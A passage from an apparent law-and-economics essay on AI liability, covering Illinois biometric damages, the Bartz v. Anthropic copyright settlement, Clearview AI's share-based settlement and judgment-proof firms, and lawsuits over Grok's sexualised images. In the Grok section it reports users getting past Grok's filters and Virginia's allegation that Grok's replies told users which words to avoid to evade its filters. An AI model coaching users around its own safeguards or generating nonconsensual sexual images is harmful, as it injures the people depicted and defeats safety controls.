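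Business groups told the Illinois Supreme Court that in more than 1,700 cases since 2019, no plaintiff had alleged a data breach or identity theft. This could mean that BIPA made companies careful or that the risk was always small. The figure isn't enough to tell which, partly because plaintiffs who can collect without proving a loss have little reason to allege one.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Federal copyright law sets statutory damages per work. Someone who infringes the copyright in a registered book owes between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and a jury or judge picks the figure. The sum does not rise with the number of copies, but the total can still be huge for an AI developer that copies a whole library.

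Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired the pirated copies. A month later he certified a class, so the three authors could sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and one trial would settle all of their claims.

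The two collections contained about 7 million files. Around 3 million were duplicates, and another 2.5 million were in languages other than English, most of which did not qualify, according to The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live*. A book also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits, which are listed in Copyright Alliance's *Top 5 Things You Need to Know*. In the end, 482,460 works qualified.

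| Sum per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (statutory minimum) | $362m |
| About $3,100 (settlement) | $1.5bn |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $14.5bn |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.4bn |

Before certification, Anthropic faced three authors. If they had owned ten eligible books between them, it could have owed at most $1.5m, and it could have afforded to lose and appeal. After certification, the maximum was more than the $61.5bn at which investors had valued the company that March. A 3% chance of owing the maximum meant an expected loss of about $2.2bn, more than the eventual settlement. Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement*, a post on a blog that warns authors about publishing scams, calls the potential loss at trial "truly catastrophic". Anthropic asked an appeals court to let it challenge the class order, but agreed to settle in August, about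 three months before the trial was due to begin.

The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and the first payments were expected in late November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that class members had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91%, while some estimates put the typical rate below 10%. The claims rate hardly matters for deterrence, however, because Anthropic pays $1.5bn regardless, and money that some owners do not claim goes to the others. The lawyers' share was modest, at roughly $101.5m, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

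Anthropic agreed to destroy its copies of the pirated files. It did not have to withdraw or retrain any model, and the authors did not win a right to payment for future training. The notice to class members, *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC notice*, states that the settlement covers only past claims and that Anthropic can still be sued over what its models produce.

This encourages developers to buy the books. At $20 each, the 482,460 works would have cost about $9.6m, less than a hundredth of the settlement, and Alsup had ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy print books, scan them and train on the scans. The company had already started moving towards bought books in early 2024, months before Bartz sued, so this lawsuit did not cause the change, although the general risk of copyright damages may have contributed to it. Other developers can use the settlement to estimate what they might have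 to pay if they use pirated copies instead.

The damages gave Anthropic a reason to change where it got its data, but not what Claude could do with it. A model trained on bought books is no safer than one trained on pirated copies of the same books. The registration conditions narrow the incentive further. A developer could avoid nearly all of the damages that Anthropic paid by leaving registered American books out of a pirated collection, even if it kept millions of foreign and unregistered ones.

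### Damages out of proportion to the harm

If the loss from each pirated copy was the $20 price of the book, Anthropic paid about 155 times the harm. Authors would put their loss higher. Even at $20, the settlement is not necessarily too large, because a firm that copies secretly will often escape liability. A multiple of 155 would make expected liability equal the harm if one such copy in 155 led to payment. Nobody knows the real proportion, and neither Congress nor the parties based their figures on an estimate of it.

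The main argument for large totals, as for fixed sums, is that small harms otherwise go unpunished. The judges in *Cothron* wrote that the Illinois legislature wanted to give companies "the strongest possible incentive" to obey the law before problems occurred. Myriam Gilles and Gary Friedman argued in *Exploding the Class Action Agency Costs Myth* (2006) that when individual claims are very small, the point of a class action is to make the company pay for the harm, and it matters much less who receives the money.

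The opposing argument is that statutory damages and class actions solve the same problem, and that together they overcorrect. The Second Circuit raised this concern in *Parker v. Time Warner* (2003). Suppose that scanning without consent does $20 of harm to each of the 1,000 workers, or $20,000 in total. If 2% of them sue individually and collect $1,000 each, the employer pays $20,000, which equals the harm. If one worker instead sues on behalf of them all, the employer pays $1m, fifty times the harm. That would still give employers the right incentive if only one in fifty faced a class action, so whether the combination overcorrects depends on how often lawyers find these cases. Lawyers can probably find violations involving a time clock on a wall more easily than those involving a file on a developer's server.

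Courts can reduce an award that is too large. In 1919 the US Supreme Court held that statutory damages violate the Constitution if they are "wholly disproportioned to the offense". *Due Process Forgotten* (Scheuerman, 2009) argues that courts should take such limits more seriously when they add up statutory damages across a class. In *Murray v. GMAC Mortgage* (2006) the Seventh Circuit preferred to certify the class first and reduce an excessive award later. That order is logical, but a company has to stay solvent until the award is reduced, and few will risk a trial to find out how large the reduction would be. Anthropic settled without learning what a jury would have awarded or whether an appeals court would have agreed with Alsup about the pirated copies.

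Judges have more discretion over damages under BIPA. The majority in *Cothron* thought that a trial judge could choose a sum that deters future violations "without destroying defendant's business". That would prevent the worst outcomes, but it would also tie damages to the company's wealth. If two employers scanned the same number of workers, the one closer to bankruptcy would pay less, and so would have less reason to take care beforehand.

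Excessive damages distort precaution least when compliance is cheap and certain. An employer that collects every signature owes nothing, so it has no reason to spend more than the forms cost, even if the alternative is $500m. The same is true of a developer that buys its books. The distortion is greater when a firm cannot be sure that it has complied. A developer that trains a speech model on a million recordings may be unable to find out who the speakers are or which of them live in Illinois. It is also unclear whether such training creates "voiceprints" at all. If it does, and 100,000 of the speakers can sue, the developer would owe $100m for negligence even with the new way of counting. It might then abandon a useful product, or go ahead and hope to avoid detection.

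A small developer might also go ahead because further violations cost it nothing once its total liability exceeds everything it owns. Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from billions of online photographs, reached that point in its BIPA case.

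## Clearview AI: a defendant that could not pay

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview AI in 2017. Its software copied photographs from social media and other public websites and turned each face into a "facial vector", a set of numbers describing the face's shape. A customer who uploads a photograph of a stranger gets back other photographs of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, relationships, politics and religion, as Judge Hamilton points out in the Seventh Circuit's ruling in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026).

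Clearview's database held about three billion images by early 2020, when the *New York Times* reported on the company, and about ten billion by October 2021, according to the Northern District of Illinois's 2025 decision in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. Clearview had collected the images without consent. At BIPA's rates of $1,000 or $5,000 per person, Clearview could have owed between $1bn and $5bn in damages for every million Illinois residents in the database, and the state has more than 12 million residents. The class's lawyers later valued the whole company at about $225m, which is equal to the damages for 225,000 people at the lower rate.

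### A settlement paid in shares

People from several states sued, and a panel of federal judges sent eleven of the cases to one court in Chicago. Settlement talks in 2022 failed because the class wanted a large cash payment. Clearview depended on money from investors and government contracts, which had dried up during the litigation. The mediator, retired federal judge Wayne Andersen, examined its finances and concluded that it could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions". Some of its lenders also held security over its technology, so in a bankruptcy they would have collected before the class.

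The two sides returned to mediation in 2023 and agreed that the class would take a share of the company instead. Under the settlement they filed in June 2024, the class would receive the value of a 23% stake, or $51.75m at the $225m valuation. Clearview would pay when it went public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could also sell the class's claim to an investor or, by 30 September 2027, demand 17% of the revenue Clearview had earned since the court approved the settlement.

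The lawyers would take 39.1% of any money the settlement raised. At the 2024 valuation, that would leave about $31.5m. The claims administrator expected 65,000 to 125,000 valid claims, so the average claimant would get roughly $250 to $485. Claimants from Illinois would each receive ten shares of the fund, those from California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. All eight original class representatives rejected the deal. The lead lawyers replaced them with four others, and the trial court approved the settlement in March 2025.

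Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, who were entitled to only one share each, appealed with help from the advocacy group Public Citizen. On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval. Hamilton held that people with one share needed their own representative. Everyone who had agreed to the split for the class came from a state whose residents got five or ten shares each, so the court could not tell whether the split was fair. He thought different payments might well be reasonable, since Illinois had by far the strongest law.

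Weissman and Claypool lost on the two objections that matter more for deterrence. The first was that the settlement put no limits on Clearview's business. Hamilton replied that BIPA could not support a nationwide order, and that no court had yet granted one on the class's other main theory, that Clearview had unfairly enriched itself. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had also barred Clearview from selling access to private companies unless it complied with BIPA. The second objection was that a stake in a startup might turn out to be worthless. Hamilton accepted that it might, but the likely alternative was a bankruptcy that paid the class little or nothing. But he told the trial court to find out what the revenue option was worth before approving a similar deal.

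The ruling sent the parties back to negotiations, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*, and the class remains unpaid more than six years after the first suit. Clearview is also fighting a fine from Britain's privacy regulator and argues that an order to delete its data could end its business, according to Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026).

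### How limited assets reduce precaution

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the standard analysis of defendants like Clearview. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000. Someone deciding how careful to be therefore ignores the part of any harm that exceeds their assets.

In the running example, where an accident does $1bn of harm, the earlier thresholds of 50 and 80 cents per dollar of harm correspond to developer assets of $500m and $800m. Basic precaution costs $10m and lowers expected liability by 2% of the developer's assets, so it pays for itself only if those assets exceed $500m. Extended precaution costs another $8m and lowers expected liability by a further 1% of assets, so the extra spending pays for itself only above $800m. The table adds precaution spending to expected liability, with the best choice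 in each row in bold.

| Developer's assets | No precaution | Basic | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200m | **$8m** | $14m | $20m |
| $600m | $24m | **$22m** | $24m |
| $900m | $36m | $28m | **$27m** |

The developer with $900m takes the right amount of precaution, even though it could not pay for the accident in full. The developer with $200m takes none, and would also release systems that it shouldn't. Its expected liability from a release is only $8m, so it would release a system that earned $9m, even though the expected harm is $40m. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100m that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

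Shavell also showed that the problem is smaller under negligence. If a court treats extended precaution as reasonable care, a developer that spends $18m on it owes nothing. That is cheaper than taking no precaution if the developer has more than $450m in assets, because 4% of its assets is then more than $18m. Under strict liability, it needed $800m to choose the same level. A developer with between $450m and $800m is therefore more careful under negligence, provided that the court can observe its precautions and knows which level to demand. Below $450m, it takes no precaution under either rule.

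Multiplying damages can deter a firm that often escapes suit, but not one that would already lose everything it owns. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) therefore separates the two cases, which earlier writers had often treated as one problem.

### Limiting the damage once an accident starts

Their main result concerns precautions that make accidents less severe. On a ship, good navigation equipment prevents wrecks, while lifeboats save people if the ship is wrecked anyway. Similarly, an AI developer might test a model to prevent accidents, and limit the harm from any that occur by building a system that detects a runaway agent and cuts off its access within minutes.

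Suppose the accident has a 1% chance of happening whatever the developer does, and causes $1bn of harm without the cut-off system or $300m with it. The system costs $2m and prevents $7m of expected harm, so it is well worth having. A developer with $200m would lose everything in an accident either way, so the system would save it nothing. A developer with $400m could pay the $300m, but its expected cost is still lower without the system ($4m) than with it ($5m, including the $2m for the system). A developer builds the system only if it has more than $500m.

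In this kind of case the firm takes either the right amount of precaution or none, because a small reduction in harm does not benefit a firm that would still be bankrupt. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest found that such a firm may also spend too much on preventing accidents. For example, a shipping company without lifeboats loses more in each wreck than it would with them, so it buys more navigation equipment than it should.

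*When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2006) identifies another reason a firm that may go bankrupt can overspend on precaution. Victims cannot collect money the firm has already spent on precaution, so precaution effectively costs the owners less than its full price. The discount is tiny for rare accidents, however. If the chance of bankruptcy is 4%, each dollar of precaution effectively costs the owners 96 cents.

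### Keeping assets out of reach

The thresholds above treat a firm's assets as fixed, but a firm can choose how much of them victims can reach. A shareholder, including a parent company, can normally lose only what it invested. If a developer with $1bn released its riskiest system through a subsidiary holding $100m, the subsidiary would have no financial reason to take even basic precaution. The plaintiffs in the Clearview case alleged that a second company, Rocky Mountain Data Analytics, served as a shell for Clearview. However, courts sometimes hold a parent liable if it abused the corporate structure or was itself careless.

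Firms can also rearrange their assets after the harm. *Injury Equity*, Schaack's 2025 article on the Clearview settlement, describes the Texas two-step, in which a company splits in two, gives one company the valuable assets and the other the lawsuits, and puts the one with the lawsuits into bankruptcy.

Secured debt has a similar effect. A developer worth $900m might borrow $300m against its technology and pay the money to its shareholders. Victims could then recover at most $600m, and the developer would drop from extended to basic precaution.

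A firm that already owes more than it has may become even more reckless. Suppose a developer with $50m has just lost a $200m lawsuit. If it pays what it can, its owners keep nothing. If it instead rushes out an untested product, it has a 10% chance of ending up with $450m and a 90% chance of ending up with nothing. The gamble leaves the firm with $45m on average, less than the $50m it has now, even before counting any harm the product does to others. But if it succeeds, the owners keep $250m after paying the judgment, so the gamble is worth an expected $25m to them. The people who won the lawsuit bear the loss, since their expected payment falls from $50m to $20m.

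Settling for shares removes much of this temptation. If those victims held 23% of the developer instead of a $200m judgment, the owners would turn down the gamble, because their 77% would be worth $38.5m without it and about $34.7m with it.

### Whether a 23% stake deters

Paying victims in shares lets them claim money that a company does not have yet. Schaack argues that lawyers, who usually get paid only if they win something, have little reason to sue a startup with no cash, however badly it has behaved. The prospect of a share of its future value gives them a reason to sue. Cash settlements also tend to depend on how much cash the defendant has, while the value of a stake depends on how investors expect the company to do. Clearview would have given up 23% of its value, while Facebook's $650m BIPA settlement came to less than 1% of Facebook's value.

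Having to give up the 23% stake would still have been a weak reason not to build the database. Suppose that Clearview would have been worth $50m if it had used only the photographs of people who agreed. It reached $225m by copying everyone's, so its owners would keep about $173m after giving up the stake. Copying would therefore have been far more profitable for them, even if they had been certain from the start that they would lose the lawsuit. Bankruptcy would have deterred them, because they could have lost everything.

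Bankrupting the company would probably have left the class with nothing, though, and lawyers don't sue when they expect to recover nothing. If the prospect of shares raised the chance of a lawsuit from 10% to 60%, owners would expect to lose about 14% of the company (60% of 23%) instead of 10% (10% of the whole company). Settlements like this one increase deterrence only if they lead to enough additional lawsuits, and there have been too few such settlements to tell whether they do.

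Damages paid as a 23% stake in the company do little to change what it does afterwards. Weissman and Claypool complained that the class's payment would depend on Clearview expanding the practice the class had sued over. If selling more searches raises the company's value by $10m, the owners gain $7.7m and the class gains $2.3m. If a privacy safeguard lowers it by $10m, both lose in the same proportions. Owners who keep 77% of every dollar will run the business much as they would if they kept all of it. The victims now have a financial reason to agree with the owners, as do the victims' lawyers, whose fee is a share of the payment.

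Schaack sees one advantage in this: the payment grows with the harm. Each new customer may violate the privacy of the people in the database again, and Clearview would owe them more as it grew. But 23% of the company's growth has no particular connection to the harm that growth causes. Clearview was expanding quickly when the parties filed the settlement in June 2024. Police searches had doubled in a year to two million, and the database had reached fifty billion images.

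Schaack also worries that startups will treat a distant payment as a cheap loan and take more risks. Investors could discourage this by avoiding companies likely to end up in this position. The Clearview negotiators limited the stake partly because a larger one might have driven away the new investors that the company needed. Equity can therefore punish a company only so much, because the victims get paid only if the company remains attractive to investors.

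She proposes that courts presume against such settlements. The parties would have to show that the company faces bankruptcy, that the shares are likely to be worth more than a claim in bankruptcy, and that no more certain form of payment would work. This would stop a company that could pay cash from offering shares to delay payment, but it would not give a company with no money any further reason to take care.

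Court orders did more to change Clearview's behaviour than the prospect of damages. The 2022 settlement with the ACLU ended its sales to most private customers nationwide, barred it from serving Illinois agencies for five years, and let Illinois residents block searches for their faces. Such an order works even against a company with no money, but it comes after the harm has started, so it is of little use against a one-time accident.

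The class might also have recovered damages from Clearview's customers who could pay. The plaintiffs sued the department store chain Macy's, both individually and as the representative of other businesses that had used Clearview. If customers had to share the damages, they would have reason to check how a supplier got its data. But the claim against Macy's was weak because Macy's had never held the biometric data, and the settlement released the company without requiring it to pay.

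### Whether frontier developers could pay

Unlike Clearview, the largest AI developers could pay large damages. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn in the *Bartz* case and carried on as before, so it could pay for an accident that did $1bn of harm. When it raised $30bn in February 2026, investors valued it at $380bn. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, made a profit of about $132bn in 2025 and ended the year with about $127bn in cash and securities.

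If an accident did $100bn of harm, Alphabet could pay for it with roughly nine months of profit. Anthropic could not pay in cash, and it could not count on raising the money by selling shares at their pre-accident price. If the accident cut Anthropic's value by 80%, to $76bn, the victims could not recover their full losses even by taking over the whole company.

But deterrence depends on how much the owners lose, regardless of who receives it. In that example, Anthropic's owners would lose all $380bn, mostly because customers and investors would leave. That loss is greater than the harm, so the owners would have ample reason to prevent the accident, even though its victims would receive only part of their compensation.

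This stops being true once the harm is well above the value of the company. Suppose that delaying a release for several months costs $3bn and lowers the chance of a $1tn accident from 0.8% to 0.4%. The delay prevents $4bn of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. But owners with $380bn to lose would reduce their own expected loss by only about $1.5bn, so they would release on time. They would need at least $750bn at stake to choose the delay. Alphabet is worth more than that, but no company could cover an accident that did tens of trillions of dollars of harm.

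A high valuation can also make precaution more expensive. Much of the valuation rests on the hope of future profits, which a developer may lose by falling behind its rivals. If the delay made those profits less likely and so reduced a $380bn valuation by 1%, it would cost the owners another $3.8bn. Much of that would go to a competitor, so that part would be a loss to the owners but not to society. A developer that expects to be worthless unless it releases first is in much the same position as the bankrupt one that rushed out an untested product.

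Which company owes the money also matters. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, but as a shareholder it would not normally owe OpenAI's damages. Someone harmed by a Google model might have to establish whether Alphabet or only a subsidiary was liable.

Smaller AI companies are closer to Clearview's position. A company that adapts a freely downloadable model might have only $5m, which is the most it could pay in damages. If it had a 4% chance of causing $1bn of harm, its expected damages would be $200,000. The threat of damages would give it no reason to spend more than that on precaution, and $200,000 pays for very little testing. It would also have little reason to buy insurance because, by Shavell's reasoning, nearly all of the premium for full cover would go towards damages it could not have paid anyway. Some laws require risky businesses to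 hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that these rules can also shut out small firms whose work is worth the risk.

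## Grok's sexualised images: charging the developer or the user

Clearview copied the photographs itself, so its victims knew whom to sue. Deciding who should pay is harder when a user asks an AI system to do something harmful. In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of strangers into sexual images. Users typed the requests, xAI's model made the images, and the social network X, which Musk also controls, published them. The law could make any of the three pay damages, and the choice determines who has a financial reason to prevent more such images.

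### What the company changed, and when

xAI's image and video generator had a "Spicy" mode for sexual content from August 2025. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups asked regulators to investigate it that month. In December, xAI gave all users tools for generating and editing images, according to a later lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Someone who saw a photograph on X could now tag Grok in a reply and ask it to alter the picture.

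The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images at random from about 4.6 million that Grok had made. It estimated that people had used Grok to post about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total is equivalent to about 190 images a minute, as Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. A lower count by the *New York Times*, cited by the North Carolina Department of Justice, found 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 41%, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Some sexualised images are lawful, so neither figure is a count of violations.

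Musk at first laughed at the images and praised X's growth in users, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In January the company restricted image generation to paying users. OPB presents this as a response to pressure from abroad, where Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans and other governments opened investigations. Winters (2026), of the Consumer Federation of America, wrote that month that regulators in India, Canada, Britain and the rest of Europe had begun to act, and urged American officials to do the same.

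On 14 January, X announced a stronger restriction, saying it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. California's attorney general announced an investigation the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). California then sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter giving it five days to explain what it was doing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. A large group of state attorneys general also wrote to the company, acknowledging that its recent measures "appear to have reduced" the number of images but asking for proof that the measures worked.

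In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people despite the restrictions, even after being told that the people had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026).

The best-known lawsuits came after the January restrictions. Complex reports that Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over images she alleged users had made of her. Eight days later, a woman using the name Jane Doe filed the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) on behalf of everyone in her position. xAI may well have expected such suits when it changed Grok. But it also faced foreign bans, several investigations and terrible publicity within about two weeks, so the effect of damages can't be separated from the effects of these other pressures. Testing it would require a similar developer that got the same publicity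 but had no prospect of paying damages.

### Whom each law charges

Congress has focused on the people who make or spread such images, through the U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, and on the platforms that host them, through the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Victims and states have mostly sued the company.

| Legal response | Who is charged | What they face |
|---|---|---|
| DEFIANCE Act (still a bill) | People who knowingly make, share or solicit an image | $150,000, or $250,000 in aggravated cases, or the victim's actual loss |
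| TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish an image, and platforms | Prosecution for publishers, and a 48-hour removal deadline for platforms |
| Victims' lawsuits | The developer | Whatever a court awards |
| Virginia's lawsuit | The developer and X | Up to $2,500 per wilful violation |
| Oregon's lawsuit | The developer and X | Up to $25,000 per wilful violation |
| xAI's own lawsuits | Users | Whatever a court awards |

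The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, at the height of the scandal. The bill was still stalled in the House on 17 November, when Paris Hilton went to the Capitol to lobby for it (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). If the House does not vote before this Congress ends, supporters will have to start again, according to Fight for the Future's campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*

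The higher sum applies when the image is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could also recover legal fees, sue under a pseudonym, and file up to ten years after discovering the image or turning 18. These provisions make it easier to sue if the victim knows whom to sue, but the bill's findings state that victims "may not be able to determine who has created the content".

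Whether the bill would apply to a developer is less clear. It covers "any person" who knowingly produced or disclosed an image and knew, or recklessly ignored, that the person shown had not consented. A company can be a person in law, so a victim could argue that xAI produced the image. xAI could answer that software handled the request and that nobody at the company knew about that image. The victim's argument would be strongest where the user had told Grok there was no consent, as Reuters did. Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* reads the bill as making only the individuals who make and spread the images liable, not the platforms. The bill also covers only realistic images that show nudity or sexual conduct, so many pictures of women in bikinis would probably fall outside it.

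The TAKE IT DOWN Act is already law. It makes it a crime to publish such images, including those made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. The removal duty became enforceable in May 2026, too late for the January images. At 190 a minute, people could have made almost 550,000 more sexualised images during the 48 hours allowed for removing the first. The duty gives a platform a reason to answer complaints, but not to stop its own model from making the images.

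### The suits against the company

By November the company faced more than a dozen lawsuits from people who alleged that users had made sexual images of them with Grok. According to Harrison Dupré, three teenagers from Tennessee allege in one suit that abusers made illegal images of one of them from school yearbook and homecoming photographs. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Baltimore sued in March, alleging that xAI had promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday use. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) asks for civil penalties and a court order.

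Virginia and Oregon were the first states to sue, on 23 November 2026. By then SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. Both states rely on consumer protection law and allege that the companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that Grok lacked protections standard in the industry, including adequate filters on requests and images, reviews by outside experts, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before its release. Virginia alleges that Grok's replies even showed users which words to avoid to get past its filters.

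The company denies that it tolerated the images. In the statement Silverman quotes, it says the people responsible deliberately broke its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also says it acted promptly to tighten those safeguards, now screens every request and finished image, and reports offenders to the police. No court has ruled on the two states' allegations.

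The penalties depend heavily on how the courts count violations, as they did under Illinois's biometric law. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Oregon wants each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic to count separately. Suppose 100,000 people in Oregon read one false assurance. The maximum penalty would be $25,000 if the court counted assurances and $2.5bn if it counted readers.

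A suit over misleading promises also gives developers a poor incentive, because they can avoid this kind of liability either by making their systems safer or by promising less, and promising less is much cheaper. Oregon partly deals with this by arguing that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was unlawful regardless of what the company had said about it. If that argument succeeds, describing the same product more honestly would not be enough to avoid liability.

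### Who can prevent the images, and who can pay

Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. Taken literally, this would put the cost of a sexualised image on the user, who can prevent it at no cost by not asking for it, but damages only influence people who expect to pay them.

Suppose 100,000 people a year each use an image generator to make one picture that does $2,000 of harm, or $200m in total. If victims find and successfully sue one user in 500, and courts award $150,000 per picture, the expected liability is $300 for a user who can pay in full and $20 for a user with only $10,000. To raise expected liability to $2,000, courts would have to award $1m per picture, which almost no user could pay. Users are therefore often judgment-proof for the same reason as Clearview, and much harder to find. Prison may deter some users with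 no money to lose, but only if they expect the police to find them.

Now suppose the developer could build a filter that blocks 90% of these requests, costs $20m a year and prevents $180m of harm. The developer would build it if it expected to pay more than about 11 cents for each dollar of harm. The developer has only one system to change, victims know where to find it, and it can usually pay.

The January episode suggests that such changes are feasible, since the company's restrictions seem to have reduced the number of images within days. Some precautions are available only to the company. For example, the attorneys general asked it to let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their pictures, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* from the D.C. Attorney General's office. Individuals could not get that control by being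 careful about what they posted.

### The case against charging the developer

Developers can fairly object to paying for deliberate misuse that they could not have stopped. In the example, misuse that gets past the filter causes $20m of harm a year. Under a negligence rule, the developer would not have to pay for that harm if the filter was reasonable, which fits the intuition that a determined abuser is more to blame than a careful company.

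xAI's claim that users worked hard to get round its safeguards is difficult to reconcile with the scale of the problem in early January. People were posting 190 sexualised images a minute, and they could ask for one in a public reply. It seems unlikely that most of them first had to defeat a serious filter. The claim is more plausible for images made after the restrictions, although the Reuters tests suggest that some of those were easy to get as well.

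Some users will also switch to other tools. According to the U.S. Senate bill, hundreds of apps can make these images, and anyone with a suitable computer can run a freely downloadable model with no filter. If half of the blocked users in the example found another tool, the filter would prevent $90m of harm instead of $180m. That would still be well worth $20m, but only the threat of being sued or prosecuted themselves could deter the many users who switched.

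A harder problem is that filters also block lawful requests. People edit pictures of real people to design costumes, advertise swimwear or mock politicians. Suppose a stricter filter would prevent another $10m of harm but refuse lawful requests worth $30m. The developer would lose $4m of that in revenue, and its users would lose the rest. A developer that pays for all the harm would adopt the filter, because it would save $10m in damages and lose only $4m, but society would be $20m worse off. The NO FAKES Act would give services a similar reason to remove lawful parodies, even though the bill would charge them less if they made an effort to comply.

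Charging the developer might also let users escape liability, because victims will usually prefer to sue a company with money. An abuser who knows this has less to fear. But the law can make both liable, and the developer can then try to recover its losses from the user. It can do this more easily than most victims could, because it has the user's account records and sometimes their payment details.

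xAI has already sued users without a court making it pay anyone first. Moon (2026), in *xAI Sues Grok User For Generating Nonconsensual Sexualized Deepfakes*, reported in July on its case against a man who had allegedly made sexualised images of adults and children, and by November the company was suing at least two people. So few cases barely change the odds for anyone else. A developer that owed damages for each image would have more reason to bring such suits, and to check who its users are before they do any harm.

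The restriction to paying users might have helped with this, since people who pay are easier to trace. It could have helped even if, as Virginia alleges, it did not stop the images and merely let the company profit from them.

### Whether a developer can pass the cost on

xAI built Grok, and its sister company published the images, so there was little reason to ask how the two should divide the damages. Often, though, one company trains a model and others pay to build products with it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, an October paper, models how much each side spends on safety in such a supply chain.

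The model has one provider and several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates an access fee with each firm separately, and each firm decides how much safety training to add. Finally, the firms compete for customers. For each unit it sells, a firm's production and accident costs come to

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the firm adds. More of either reduces accidents. The cost that training can remove is b, while a covers production and the accident costs that would remain however much training anyone did. The exponent β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The other exponent, ρ, is below one because the provider's general data suit a firm's particular product less well than the firm's own.

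In the basic version only the firms pay for accidents. The provider still has some reason to make its model safer, because firms will pay more for a safer model. Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since a firm with lower accident costs can take sales from its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit.

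For example, suppose $10m of safety training by the provider would save each of ten firms $2m. The total saving is $20m, so the training should go ahead. But if the provider can capture only 40% of that saving, or $8m, through higher fees, it will not do the training. The firms would be better off jointly paying the provider the full $10m, but each negotiates alone.

In the model, making the provider liable doesn't change spending on safety if it only moves an existing cost from the firm to the provider. Suppose a firm pays $10 in fees for every 1,000 requests and expects to pay another $4 for accidents. If a new law makes the provider pay $3 of that $4, the provider raises its fee to $13. The firm still pays $14 in total, and the provider still has $10 left after paying for accidents. Together they lose as much from an accident as before, so they spend the same on safety. The economist Ronald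 Coase argued more generally in 1960 that if two parties can bargain easily, it matters little which of them the law charges.

Adding to total liability has two opposing effects. It makes each accident more expensive for firms, which encourages them to spend on safety. It also makes the business less profitable, so firms sell less and have less to gain from safety training. The first effect is larger when training can prevent most of the accidents that firms pay for.

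The result about moving costs depends on the provider negotiating with each firm over safety as well as the fee. That is plausible for a large customer with its own contract, but less so for thousands of small app makers who accept standard terms. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer with more training data. The model assumes that the accident costs training can remove are small compared with the firms' business, so no accident in it is large enough to bankrupt anyone.

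The victims of Grok's images were often strangers who had no contract with the company. Here too, moving a fixed bill between a provider and a firm would make no difference, because the two would still bargain over the same total. But that total is likely to be too small. Dissatisfied customers can leave or demand a lower price, so a firm bears some of the cost of its mistakes even if nobody sues. A woman whose photograph a user alters can't do either, so the firm may lose nothing unless a court or regulator makes it pay. Liability for harm to strangers therefore usually adds to the total.

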